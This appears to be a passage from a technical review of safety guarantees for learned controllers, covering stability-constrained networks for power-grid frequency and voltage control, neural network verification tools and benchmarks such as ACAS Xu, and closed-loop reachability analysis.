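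On a real grid, generators also swing against one another. Cui and colleagues gave each bus its own frequency and phase angle and made the power flow between two buses depend on the sine of their angle difference. Each controller measures only its local frequency. Their Lyapunov function is the sum of the kinetic term, the energy stored in the angle differences and a small correction. This function falls if every controller's output increases with frequency and the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees. They assumed that lines lose no power and that every voltage stays at 1 p.u.

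According to the theorem, the grid settles from any starting point with angle differences below 90 degrees, whatever the frequencies. This seems too strong, because two generators 89 degrees apart and separating fast will pass 90 degrees, where the proof no longer applies. The proof does work for a smaller region, in which V starts low enough that the angle differences cannot reach 90 degrees.

The researchers tested the controllers on the 39-bus New England grid, using a simulator more detailed than the model in the proof, with sixth-order generator models, turbine governors and the circuits inverters use to measure frequency. The baseline was linear droop control, in which power is proportional to the frequency deviation, with an optimised slope for each bus. The loss was a weighted sum of the largest frequency deviation and the control effort. Averaged over random starting conditions,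 it was about 11% lower for the monotone network than for droop control. After a sudden load increase, the largest deviation was similar under both controllers, but the monotone network used much less power.

Cui and colleagues also trained an unrestricted network. Its training loss settled at a finite value, as the monotone network's did, but it produced large, unstable oscillations in the test. They explain that training can cover only a finite number of trajectories. Each trajectory also lasted only two seconds, so a slowly growing oscillation might have added little to the loss in that time.

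### Voltage control on distribution grids

The same condition works for voltage, but it needs a different Lyapunov function. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, let each inverter choose u, the rate at which it changes its reactive power, from the voltage at its own bus. In the linear model of a distribution grid, the voltages then obey dv/dt = Xu, where the matrix X depends on the reactances of the lines. The Lyapunov function is

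V = ½ uᵀXu

and its rate of change is (Xu)ᵀ(∂u/∂v)(Xu). If every inverter does nothing inside the permitted band and responds more strongly the further its voltage is outside, V falls until all voltages are back in the band. The designer does not need to know X. It is enough that the grid branches without loops and that every line has positive resistance and reactance.

Shi, Qu and colleagues tested this on a model of a 56-bus Southern California Edison network with five solar generators. They compared it with a linear controller and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard learning algorithm without the restriction. The table gives averages over 500 scenarios that began with a voltage violation, each limited to 100 steps.

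| Controller | Steps to recover | Reactive power used (MVAr) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48.4 | 179.1 |
| DDPG | 42.9 | 152.5 |
| DDPG with monotone network | 32.0 | 119.3 |

Plain DDPG left the final voltage outside the ±5% band in 30% to 40% of scenarios, whereas the monotone policy always recovered. If each failure counted as 100 steps, plain DDPG needed only about 5 to 18 steps on average in the scenarios where it succeeded. Those scenarios may have been easier, but the monotonicity restriction may also have slowed the monotone policy.

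The theorem assumes a controller at every bus. With controllers at only five buses, the same argument covers only the voltages at those five.

Real inverters also act at intervals, which limits how strongly they may respond. Consider one bus where reactive power changes the voltage by x per MVAr, a controller with slope k, and a time T between actions. Ignoring the band in which the controller does nothing, each action multiplies the voltage error by 1 − kxT. The error dies out only if

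0 < kxT < 2

With x = 0.02 p.u. per MVAr and T = 1 second, k must stay below 100. At k = 75, each error is half the size of the last and has the opposite sign. At k = 125, each error is one and a half times the size of the last, again with the opposite sign, so the voltage swings more and more widely.

In *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved the general version for many buses. The upper bound depends on X, so the guarantee now depends on the grid's parameters. They argue that the bound is easy to meet in most cases because inverters sample thousands of times a second. Their simulations used a step of one second, so they checked the bound separately for every trained policy. The network's form guaranteed the direction of the response but not its maximum strength. On single-phase and three-phase versions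 of 13-bus and 123-bus networks, with initial violations of 5% to 15%, the policies cut the control cost by more than 26.7% and the recovery time by 23.6% on average compared with a linear policy.

*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) also builds the slope bounds into the network. It chooses the bounds by optimisation, rather than using the same one at every bus, to leave training as much freedom as possible. This reduced the average cost by about 5% compared with a uniform bound and 18% compared with linear control. Controllers that share measurements have even more freedom. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025), they have to satisfy a monotonicity condition only as a group, and the linear model still settles at a unique equilibrium.

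### Stable but outside the limits

A stable grid can still violate its operating limits permanently. In the single-generator model, let p = −0.1, D = 1 and u(w) = w, so that demand exceeds generation by 10% and the controller is increasing. Solving −0.1 − w − w = 0 gives the equilibrium w* = −0.05. On a 50 Hz grid, the frequency settles smoothly at 47.5 Hz, far outside any operating limit.

With a steeper controller, u(w) = 9w, the frequency settles closer to nominal, at −0.01, or 49.5 Hz. But if the device can inject at most 0.05, the equilibrium is −0.05 again, however steep the slope. The Lyapunov proof is valid in all three cases because it shows only that the frequency reaches w*, not that w* is acceptable.

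Controllers that act on the accumulated deviation can remove the lasting error. If s is the running total of w and the controller responds to s, the system can settle only where w = 0, because s would otherwise keep changing. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) uses a monotone network in this way and proves, under conditions on the generators' costs, that the grid reaches the cheapest steady state. The method does not limit how far the frequency drops before it settles, and it works only if the devices can supply the missing power.

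The voltage guarantee has a similar gap. Shi, Qu and colleagues define a grid as stable if its voltages eventually return to the permitted band. Their proof sets no deadline, unlike the voltage-recovery standard in the load-shedding experiment described earlier. Feng, Shi and colleagues give a stricter slope condition under which the Lyapunov function shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step. This guarantees a rate of recovery but still permits violations at the start.

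### Imitating an optimiser in a microgrid

In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own, both stable and within a frequency limit. Their microgrid combined diesel generators with wind turbines, which can briefly release energy from their spinning rotors when the frequency falls.

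The network learns by imitation rather than trial and error. For each of many sampled disturbances, an optimiser is given the disturbance's size and calculates the smallest turbine response that keeps the frequency within its limit. The network then learns to reproduce these responses from measurements of the generator and turbine, without the disturbance's size as an input.

To prove stability, Kamal and colleagues use a linear model with four state variables and the Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx. They separate the network's weights from its nonlinear activation functions and use only the fact that each activation stays between two straight lines. For example, tanh(v) lies between 0 and v. Stability follows if a matrix that depends on the weights and P is positive definite. Training alternates between improving the imitation and finding a matrix that satisfies this condition, while bringing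 the two results closer together.

Unlike a monotone network, this one can be unstable, depending on its weights. Training stops once the weights match the certified matrix within a tolerance, so the final weights need a separate check. The stability condition also does not cover lasting disturbances, such as a new load, which usually stays connected and shifts the equilibrium.

A comparison with linear controllers shows why the stability condition matters. A linear controller trained on one disturbance without the condition kept the first frequency dip within the limit, but the frequency then oscillated with growing amplitude. With a stability condition, the linear controller kept the frequency within the limit and it settled. However, the linear controller could not imitate the optimiser across disturbances of different sizes, which the neural network could.

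The final test used a detailed nonlinear simulation of a 33-node microgrid with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. The lower frequency limit was 59.5 Hz on a 60 Hz system. After a disturbance of 0.75 MW, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the learned controller and about 59.5 Hz with it. The optimiser uses as little turbine power as possible, so the network learned to operate right at the limit, and in the simpler linear model the frequency fell slightly below it in some runs. Kamal and colleagues argue that such brief violations would not normally trigger load shedding, and that a designer could train with a stricter limit. Both points are reasonable, but despite the "performance-guaranteed" in the paper's title, compliance with the frequency limit was only tested, not guaranteed.

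The researchers also set small network outputs to zero after training, because the network never produced exactly zero when nothing was wrong. The stability proof does not cover this change or the use of two learned controllers at once, although tests with two controllers succeeded in simulation.

### Adding barrier functions

Lyapunov functions certify stability, and the barrier functions described earlier certify that limits hold. Both matter for *transient stability*, the ability of generators to stay in step after a large fault. In principle, a barrier function could keep the angle differences below 90 degrees, where the Lyapunov proof of Cui and colleagues applies. But the devices would need enough power to stop the generators from separating, which may be impossible after a severe short circuit.

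Kamal and colleagues cite two earlier studies that embed barrier functions in reinforcement learning to certify frequency control actions. Kushwaha and Biron report that methods combining the two kinds of function have been the most active part of this field since 2022. They say it is an open problem whether a controller can satisfy both conditions at once when the model is uncertain.

### Objections to the models

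All these proofs concern simplified grids, since the frequency model and the linear voltage model both ignore line losses. Researchers usually reply that the controllers also settled in more realistic simulations. Feng, Shi and colleagues, for instance, used the linear model only for the proof and the full nonlinear equations in every test. Such tests are good evidence that the results do not depend on the simplification, but they cover a finite set of scenarios, and researchers consider that kind of evidence insufficient to show that an unrestricted neural network is stable.

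Delays are a more serious problem because they can make an increasing controller unstable. If a controller with slope k responds to the frequency as it was τ seconds ago, and natural damping is negligible, the single-generator model becomes

M dw/dt = −k w(t − τ)

With a delay of τ, the system is stable only if kτ/M is below π/2. If M is 10 seconds and k is 50, the delay must stay below about 0.31 seconds. Local controllers avoid communication delays, but measurement and actuation still take time. A designer can cap the slope to allow for the delay, but this weakens the response and requires a more accurate estimate of M.

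Saturation, the point at which a device reaches its maximum output, affects the two problems differently. In frequency control, a capped function still never decreases, and natural damping settles the frequency, though perhaps at an unacceptable value. The voltage theorem requires the controller's response to grow without bound as the voltage error grows. It also assumes an inverter can accumulate as much reactive power as it needs, which no real inverter can do. Once the inverters reach their rated limits, the voltage may stay outside the band indefinitely.

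The proofs also treat an inverter as a device that delivers the requested power immediately, but its internal control loops have their own dynamics, which can interact with the grid. Cui and colleagues included the frequency-measuring loops in their simulations but not in the proof. They expect synchronous generators and inverters to share the grid for the near and intermediate future, and their model suits that mixture. On a grid with almost no rotating generators, the equation behind the proof might no longer describe the frequency well.

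### Why few defence tasks have this structure

The grid proofs rely on the fact that pushing back against a deviation in a power grid always reduces it, and a larger push reduces it faster. Aircraft lack this property over much of their range, because lift increases with the angle of attack only up to the stall, then falls. A controller that pulls the nose up harder the more the aircraft sinks has a response that increases with the deviation, as the proofs require, but beyond the stall it makes the aircraft sink faster.

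Many military tasks also have no equilibrium from which a Lyapunov function could measure distance. In a dogfight, the best position changes as the opponent moves, and a pilot who settles into steady flight is an easy target. A Lyapunov function could show that an aircraft returns to a chosen heading, but not that it will win the fight.

The method is more promising for narrower tasks, such as holding altitude, heading and speed, which the learned controller did in simulations by Molnar and colleagues. A designer could restrict that controller to a range of speeds and angles where the aircraft responds predictably, and leave tactics to another policy. The proof would then hold only while the aircraft stayed within that range. The method fits microgrids on military bases more closely, since they follow the same equations as civilian ones.

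## Verifying a trained network

Most trained policies lack the special structure that makes monotone networks stable. But their weights are fixed after training, so each network is just a very long formula. Software can analyse this formula and prove statements about every input in a region, including untested inputs.

### A question about one decision

*Step-wise verification* concerns a single output of the network. An engineer specifies a region of inputs, X, and a set of forbidden outputs, Y. A program called a verifier then determines whether

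some x in X gives f(x) in Y

where f is the network. An input of this kind is a *counterexample*, and it shows that the policy violates the property. If none exists, the property holds over the whole region. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. X contains every sensor reading close to the nominal one, to allow for noise, and Y contains the outputs in which "forward" has the highest score.

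The verifier needs no model of the robot or its surroundings, which makes the problem much easier than analysing the policy and the system together. But the result covers only one decision at a time. For example, a policy that never discharges a battery above its rated power can still empty the battery just before the evening peak.

The proof must also match how the controller chooses actions. A proof that a forbidden action never has the highest score rules that action out only if the deployed controller always takes the highest-scoring action. A controller that samples from a softmax could still choose the forbidden action, because softmax gives every unmasked action some probability.

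### Exact search

Most verifiers work best on networks built from ReLU neurons, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it returns zero. If it is known which neurons are on, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether a forbidden output is possible. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, which is too many to check one by one.

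Exact methods search these combinations without trying them all. One method gives each uncertain neuron a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output r satisfies

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ uδ, r ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 1 forces r = z, and setting δ = 0 forces r = 0. A mixed-integer solver can then search for a forbidden output.

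In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear problems, to treat a neuron's input and output as separate variables whose values may at first be inconsistent. The algorithm repairs the inconsistencies as it goes and splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases only when necessary. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the method is practical because many neurons never need a split. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, is sound (it never declares an unsafe network safe) and complete (it always reaches an answer, given enough time).

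### Bound propagation

Another method needs less computation. It calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible output but is usually wider than the true range. If this range does not overlap the forbidden set, the property holds. If it does overlap, the property may still hold, because the overlap may contain only outputs that the network never produces.

Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

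y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1

The property to verify is that y never exceeds 0.8. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the simplest bounds put y between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are inconclusive because they allow values above 0.8. They are loose because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first term and at most 0.5 in the second.

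Splitting the region at 0.5 and keeping track of the linear formulas removes this error:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, the second neuron is off, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, both neurons are on, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The output therefore lies between 0 and 0.5, which proves the property.

*Branch and bound* automates this procedure. The verifier calculates bounds, splits any region where they are inconclusive, and repeats this on the parts. In the example, even the simplest bounds work if the verifier splits the right half once more, at 0.75, because the upper bound on each piece becomes 0.75. A stricter property needs more pieces. On the right half, a piece of width w has an upper bound of 0.5 + w, so proving a limit of 0.51 takes 50 pieces. These bounds cannot prove a limit of exactly 0.5, even though it is true.

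Better bounds reduce the number of splits. For any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least α(x − 0.5), so

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0 the bound is 1, which is inconclusive, but with α = 1 it is 0.5, which proves the property without any split. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN tunes many such parameters at once by gradient ascent. Further parameters, called β, tighten the bounds after a split, using the fact that the split fixes a neuron as on or off. The program processes thousands of regions in parallel on graphics processors. It won the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

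### The ACAS Xu networks

Since *Reluplex*, the standard test for verifiers has been a set of networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers used dynamic programming to calculate a table of the best advice for each combination of positions and speeds. The table took up about two gigabytes, too much for the aircraft's computers, so Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. The networks learned from this table rather than by trial and error, although Marzari and colleagues list them alongside reinforcement-learning policies.

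The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed value when the intruder is far away and much slower.

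The benchmark has ten properties. Verifiers check four of them on all 45 networks and six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. In the original experiments, the problems took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, PyRAT, took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 problems, excluding start-up time. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

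The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Many of those 47 concern a rule that "clear of conflict" must not be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slower. Breaking this rule would cause a needless turn, not a collision. The 2026 competition also included 50 new problems labelled "monotonic ACAS Xu", and four tools found a counterexample to every one. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of these problems, so the problems' importance for an aircraft is unclear.

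### Worst cases in power systems

Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis applied these methods to power grids in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019). Their networks classified operating points as secure or insecure, based on either N-1 security or the grid's stability after small disturbances. They used mixed-integer programming to find regions where the classification could not change, and to find adversarial examples, inputs where a tiny change in the measurements changes the classification. The test grids had 9, 14 and 162 buses.

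In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Chatzivasileiadis and two colleagues turned to networks that predict the cheapest dispatch of generators. They used a linear model of power flow, so the load on each line is a linear function of the network's output. A solver can then calculate the worst overload directly:

maximise (flow on the line − its limit) over all permitted demands

On grids with up to 300 buses, the proven worst-case violations were up to ten times larger than the worst found by conventional testing. They occurred at the edges of the range of demands used in training. Random samples rarely reach these edges when there are many inputs. If 20 loads vary independently, the chance that a sample puts them all in the top or bottom tenth of their ranges is about one in 10¹⁴. Training on a wider range than the network would face in use reduced the worst-case violations.

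The full, nonlinear equations for alternating current are harder to handle. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022), Samuel Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis start from a loose approximation of these equations and tighten it only where it affects the answer. On grids with 14 to 200 buses, their bounds on the worst prediction error were often orders of magnitude tighter than those of a commercial solver.

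The competition includes a dispatch benchmark from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its designers appended layers to each dispatch network that calculate how far the predicted dispatch violates power balance and the line, generator and voltage limits, so the verifier checks physical consequences as well as the network's own output. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems, with 62 proofs and six counterexamples. The designers had chosen problems in which a simple gradient-based search found no violation, so that search had missed the violations in these six.

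A proof in this benchmark shows only that the violation stays within a chosen tolerance. The benchmark varies the demands in a small box around a known case, and its designers acknowledge that this variation does not exactly match physical laws. A counterexample may therefore be a situation that would never arise on a real grid.

Each of these grid networks classifies operating points, imitates an optimiser or approximates power flow, and none is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The same verifiers would work on such a policy if it used the same kinds of neuron. For example, an engineer could check whether the policy ever disconnects a line while the parallel line is above 90% of its limit.

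### How reliable the verifiers are

The competition grew from eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 teams and 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. The table gives the 2026 results of alpha-beta-CROWN on selected benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
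|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power dispatch | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be difficult | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Vibecheck came second, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and had no incorrect results in the regular benchmarks. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model wrote the code from their instructions.

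Eight of the 13 tools gave incorrect results, which include claimed violations without a valid counterexample. The winner had one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, including 86 on a single benchmark of text classifiers. A verifier is a complicated program, and an error in it can produce a false proof that an unsafe policy is safe.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. The competition accepts such a claim unless another tool finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 image problems, a tool called ACT reported all of them as proved, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved only 123. It is unclear whether ACT's result is a real advance or an error, because the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that verifiers produce proofs that a separate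 program can check.

### Measuring how often a policy fails

A counterexample identifies one failure but does not show how common failures are. Corsi's thesis, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), introduces a verifier called ProVe that estimates how likely a policy is to violate a property. Corsi considers it practically impossible for training alone to produce a policy with no violations, so he trains policies with soft constraints, verifies the hard constraints afterwards, and deploys only policies that pass.

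Other methods map the unsafe part of the input region, which helps in deciding where to train further or run a shield. For a vertical collision-avoidance network, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region. The PREMAP method covered 91% of it in 13 seconds without error, and a probabilistic method covered about as much in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. The difference in speed was proportionally smaller for a policy that steers an aircraft into formation with another. PREMAP covered 79% of the unsafe region in 656 seconds, and the probabilistic method covered 90% in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3%.

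A policy encounters some inputs more often than others, so the size of the unsafe region is not the probability of an accident. Even if the region is small, the policy may encounter inputs from it much of the time, or never.

### What limits verification

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Practical problems are often much easier than the worst case, as the ACAS Xu results show, but engineers cannot tell in advance whether verifying a new policy will take seconds or weeks.

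The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on the width of the input region than on the size of the network. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, because each property allowed only small changes to one picture. A grid operator wants a policy to be safe across the full range of demand and weather. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) trained a policy for a 14-bus grid with 512 hidden neurons, not many more than an ACAS Xu network, but the policy receives about 170 measurements instead of five. Halving the range of each input creates 32 boxes for five inputs and about 10⁵¹ for 170. Splitting neurons instead of inputs avoids some of this growth, but the bounds on such wide regions are too loose to determine whether many of the neurons are active.

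A wide region also contains impossible inputs. Line flows depend on the power entering and leaving each bus, so a box that lets these values vary independently includes combinations that no grid can produce. The verifier may return a counterexample that could never occur. Adding the physical relationships as constraints removes these cases but makes verification harder. Policies with memory have the same difficulty, because verifying them requires determining which internal states they could reach. Marzari and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

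Verification also requires someone to write the properties. The ten properties for ACAS Xu describe a few situations in which the right advice is obvious. For a power grid, it is much harder to state which of thousands of topology actions are wrong in a given state, because that depends on the resulting power flow. A list of properties, like a list of constraints, may also be incomplete.

Finally, most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two 0.4s first and then adding their sum to 1,000 gives 1,001. Two processors that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce different outputs from the same network. Until 2026, the competition allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another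 could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now require a counterexample to meet the original specification on a fixed version of the software before it can overturn another tool's proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the implementation. An engineer can reduce the problem by proving a slightly stricter property, such as a voltage limit of 1.049 p.u. instead of 1.05, if the margin is larger than the possible rounding error.

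### Policies small enough to read

Another option is to replace the network with a simpler model. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a neural policy to choose among 219 topology actions on Grid2Op's 14-bus grid. They then recorded its choices in states where a line was above 85% of its limit, and trained a decision tree with at most 100 leaves to imitate them. The table compares the controllers over 100 test runs of up to three weeks each.

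| Controller | Average steps survived (maximum 6,048) | Runs that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 1,584 | 3 |
| Neural network | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree outlasted the network it imitated. The researchers suggest this was because the network was only partly trained and sometimes drew poor actions at random, while the tree always chose the network's most common action. The task may also have been simple. One leaf covered 90% of the recorded states and always prescribed the same change at one substation. The researchers did not test a controller that always made that change, so it is unclear how much the other 99 leaves contributed.

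A tree of this size is much easier to verify than a network. Each leaf covers a box of inputs and gives a single action, so a program can answer any single-step question about simple ranges by checking at most 100 boxes. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not do this, and they describe the tree as a candidate controller that still needs separate safety filters. In one run, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. A proof about the tree would not apply to the original network, since the two chose the same action in only 78% of test states.

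A policy in a readable form can still be too long for a person to read. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, shorten tree policies by removing parts and running the policy again. They keep a change only if a statistical test finds that performance is not meaningfully worse. If the test uses average return, it does little to prevent the removal of a branch that handles a rare emergency.

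In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), the policies for a metal-rolling process are short Python programs, so an expert can check and change each threshold before use. The best program contained a branch that could never run. This fault was harmless, and a reader can spot it in code but not in a network's weights. But the search produced dozens of candidates, each with a practically unlimited number of possible inputs, so the researchers added an automated audit.

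For safety, it may be enough to make the filter readable and leave the policy as a network. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a simulated village supplied by a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators, using a year of real data on demand and wind. Each device has its own small filter, called a shield, and higher-level shields enforce the constraints that link several devices. An engineer can therefore check the rules for the battery without studying the generators.

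The learned policy reduced fuel consumption by 24% without extra battery wear, and the shields kept it within every constraint. A Lagrangian version reduced violations but used more fuel. Each shield predicts the effect of an action with a *digital twin*, a simulator updated with sensor readings. The guarantee holds only if the twins are accurate and the shields are correct. In the experiment, the twins received the exact state of every device, so the results do not show how well the shields would work with sensor errors.

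## Verifying the controlled system over time

Proving that each decision satisfies a safety property does not prove that a whole run is safe. One of the ACAS Xu properties requires the network to command a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network that alternated each second between equal left and right turns would satisfy this property at every step, yet the aircraft would keep flying towards the intruder. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) points out that safety also depends on how the aircraft responds and on the advice that follows.

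Small errors can also accumulate. If a slightly biased policy drains 0.1% of a battery's capacity at each step, which is within the permitted 0.5%, a full battery will be empty after 1,000 five-minute steps, or about three and a half days. The policy's actions also determine which states it reaches next, so an early mistake can lead to states that were rare in training, where further mistakes are more likely.

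A robot experiment shows how much the two kinds of safety can differ. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to steer a wheeled robot around eight obstacles using 25 inputs, mostly laser distance readings. After training, they bounded the actions each policy could choose if its inputs were off by up to 0.01. They then simulated nine of those actions for one control interval and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision. The check took 2.5 seconds per state, or almost four minutes per run.

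A policy trained with a Lagrangian limit on average cost passed this check in 94.3% of states but collided in 36% of runs. An unconstrained policy passed in more states than one trained with another average-cost method (98.4% against 97.4%) but also collided more often (15% of runs against 4%). The researchers' own policy, trained with a CVaR constraint, did best on both measures, passing in 99.1% of states and colliding in 1.7% of runs. On a physical robot, its collision rate rose to 8%, although it still passed in 99% of states. He and colleagues state that the check is "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety".

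### Enclosing every possible run

*Closed-loop verification* analyses the policy and the controlled system together. The main method, *reachability analysis*, follows a whole set of states instead of one simulated run:

1. Enclose all possible starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Use a network verifier to bound every action that the policy could choose inside the box.
3. Calculate a new shape that contains every state to which these states and actions could lead by the next decision.
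4. If the new shape does not overlap the unsafe states, return to step 2 with it.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls the resulting chain of shapes a forward reachable tube. Exact shapes are too hard to compute for a neural policy and a nonlinear system, so each computed shape is larger than the exact one. If the tube contains no unsafe states, no run of the model from the starting set reaches one within the time covered. If the tube does contain an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, as with loose bounds on a single output.

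The system's state also changes between decisions. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that holds the action constant during each control interval and encloses the whole path over that interval. The method represents the path with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added range that bounds their error.

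The tube tends to widen over time, even when the system is settling. Suppose a voltage error x lies between −0.02 and 0.02 p.u., and the policy corrects half of the error at each step. A tool that keeps only ranges adds an error of ±0.02 to a correction of ±0.01 and gets ±0.03, because it does not record that a positive error always comes with a negative correction. After ten steps, its range is ±1.15 p.u., while the true error is at most 0.00002 p.u. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) mentions methods that similarly allow the controller to output its extreme values at every state.

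Better tools keep a formula that links the action to the state, such as

u = −0.5x + e, with e between −0.001 and 0.001

The next error is then 0.5x + e, and the enclosure shrinks towards ±0.002. But an enclosure can still swell because of its shape. If the system rotates a square by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is 41% wider than the original. If the tool then rotates and encloses each new box in the same way, the enclosure is 32 times as wide after ten steps.

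Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the swelling, but each piece needs its own analysis. Another remedy is to calculate many steps at once, which *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls one-shot reachability. This avoids rounding up at every step, but the verifier has to treat many linked copies of the network as one large formula. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with analysis backwards from the specification, to limit computation that rises steeply with the number of state variables.

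*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that a controller usually performs better at a higher decision frequency, but that raising the frequency reduces how much of the state space a verifier can cover.

### What current tools can verify

The main public comparison of tools for verifying systems with neural controllers is an annual competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. The largest systems had 12 state variables, and no controller had more than about a thousand neurons. The table gives selected results for three of the tools. A time means that the tool proved the requirement.

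| System | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | undecided | no result | undecided |
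| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller starting set | undecided | no result |

The number of state variables does not predict well how hard a system is to verify. CORA took half a minute to prove that the quadrotor meets its requirement, but the tube it computed for the docking spacecraft, which has only four variables, "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

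The size of the starting set strongly affects whether verification succeeds and how long it takes. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made the starting ranges 100 times narrower. For the cart and pole, whose controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, CORA needed ranges 40% as wide as specified. Because the system has four variables, these narrower ranges cover less than 3% of the original set.

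Training can make a policy easier to verify. CORA verified a robot controller trained on whole sets of uncertain states about 180 times faster than one with the same architecture trained on single points.

A proof also depends on how often the controller is assumed to update its command. Three tools proved the requirement for a single pendulum whose controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model continuous updates, and under that assumption the same controller failed the requirement.

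Marzari and colleagues describe as an open problem the lack of standard benchmarks for verifying reinforcement-learning policies over several steps. The competition only partly fills this gap, because most of its networks were trained to imitate another controller. Sasaki and colleagues identify only the docking and robot controllers as trained by reinforcement learning, and no tool fully solved the docking benchmark. The results were essentially the same as in 2025, except that JuliaReach ran faster.

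### Collision avoidance in closed loop

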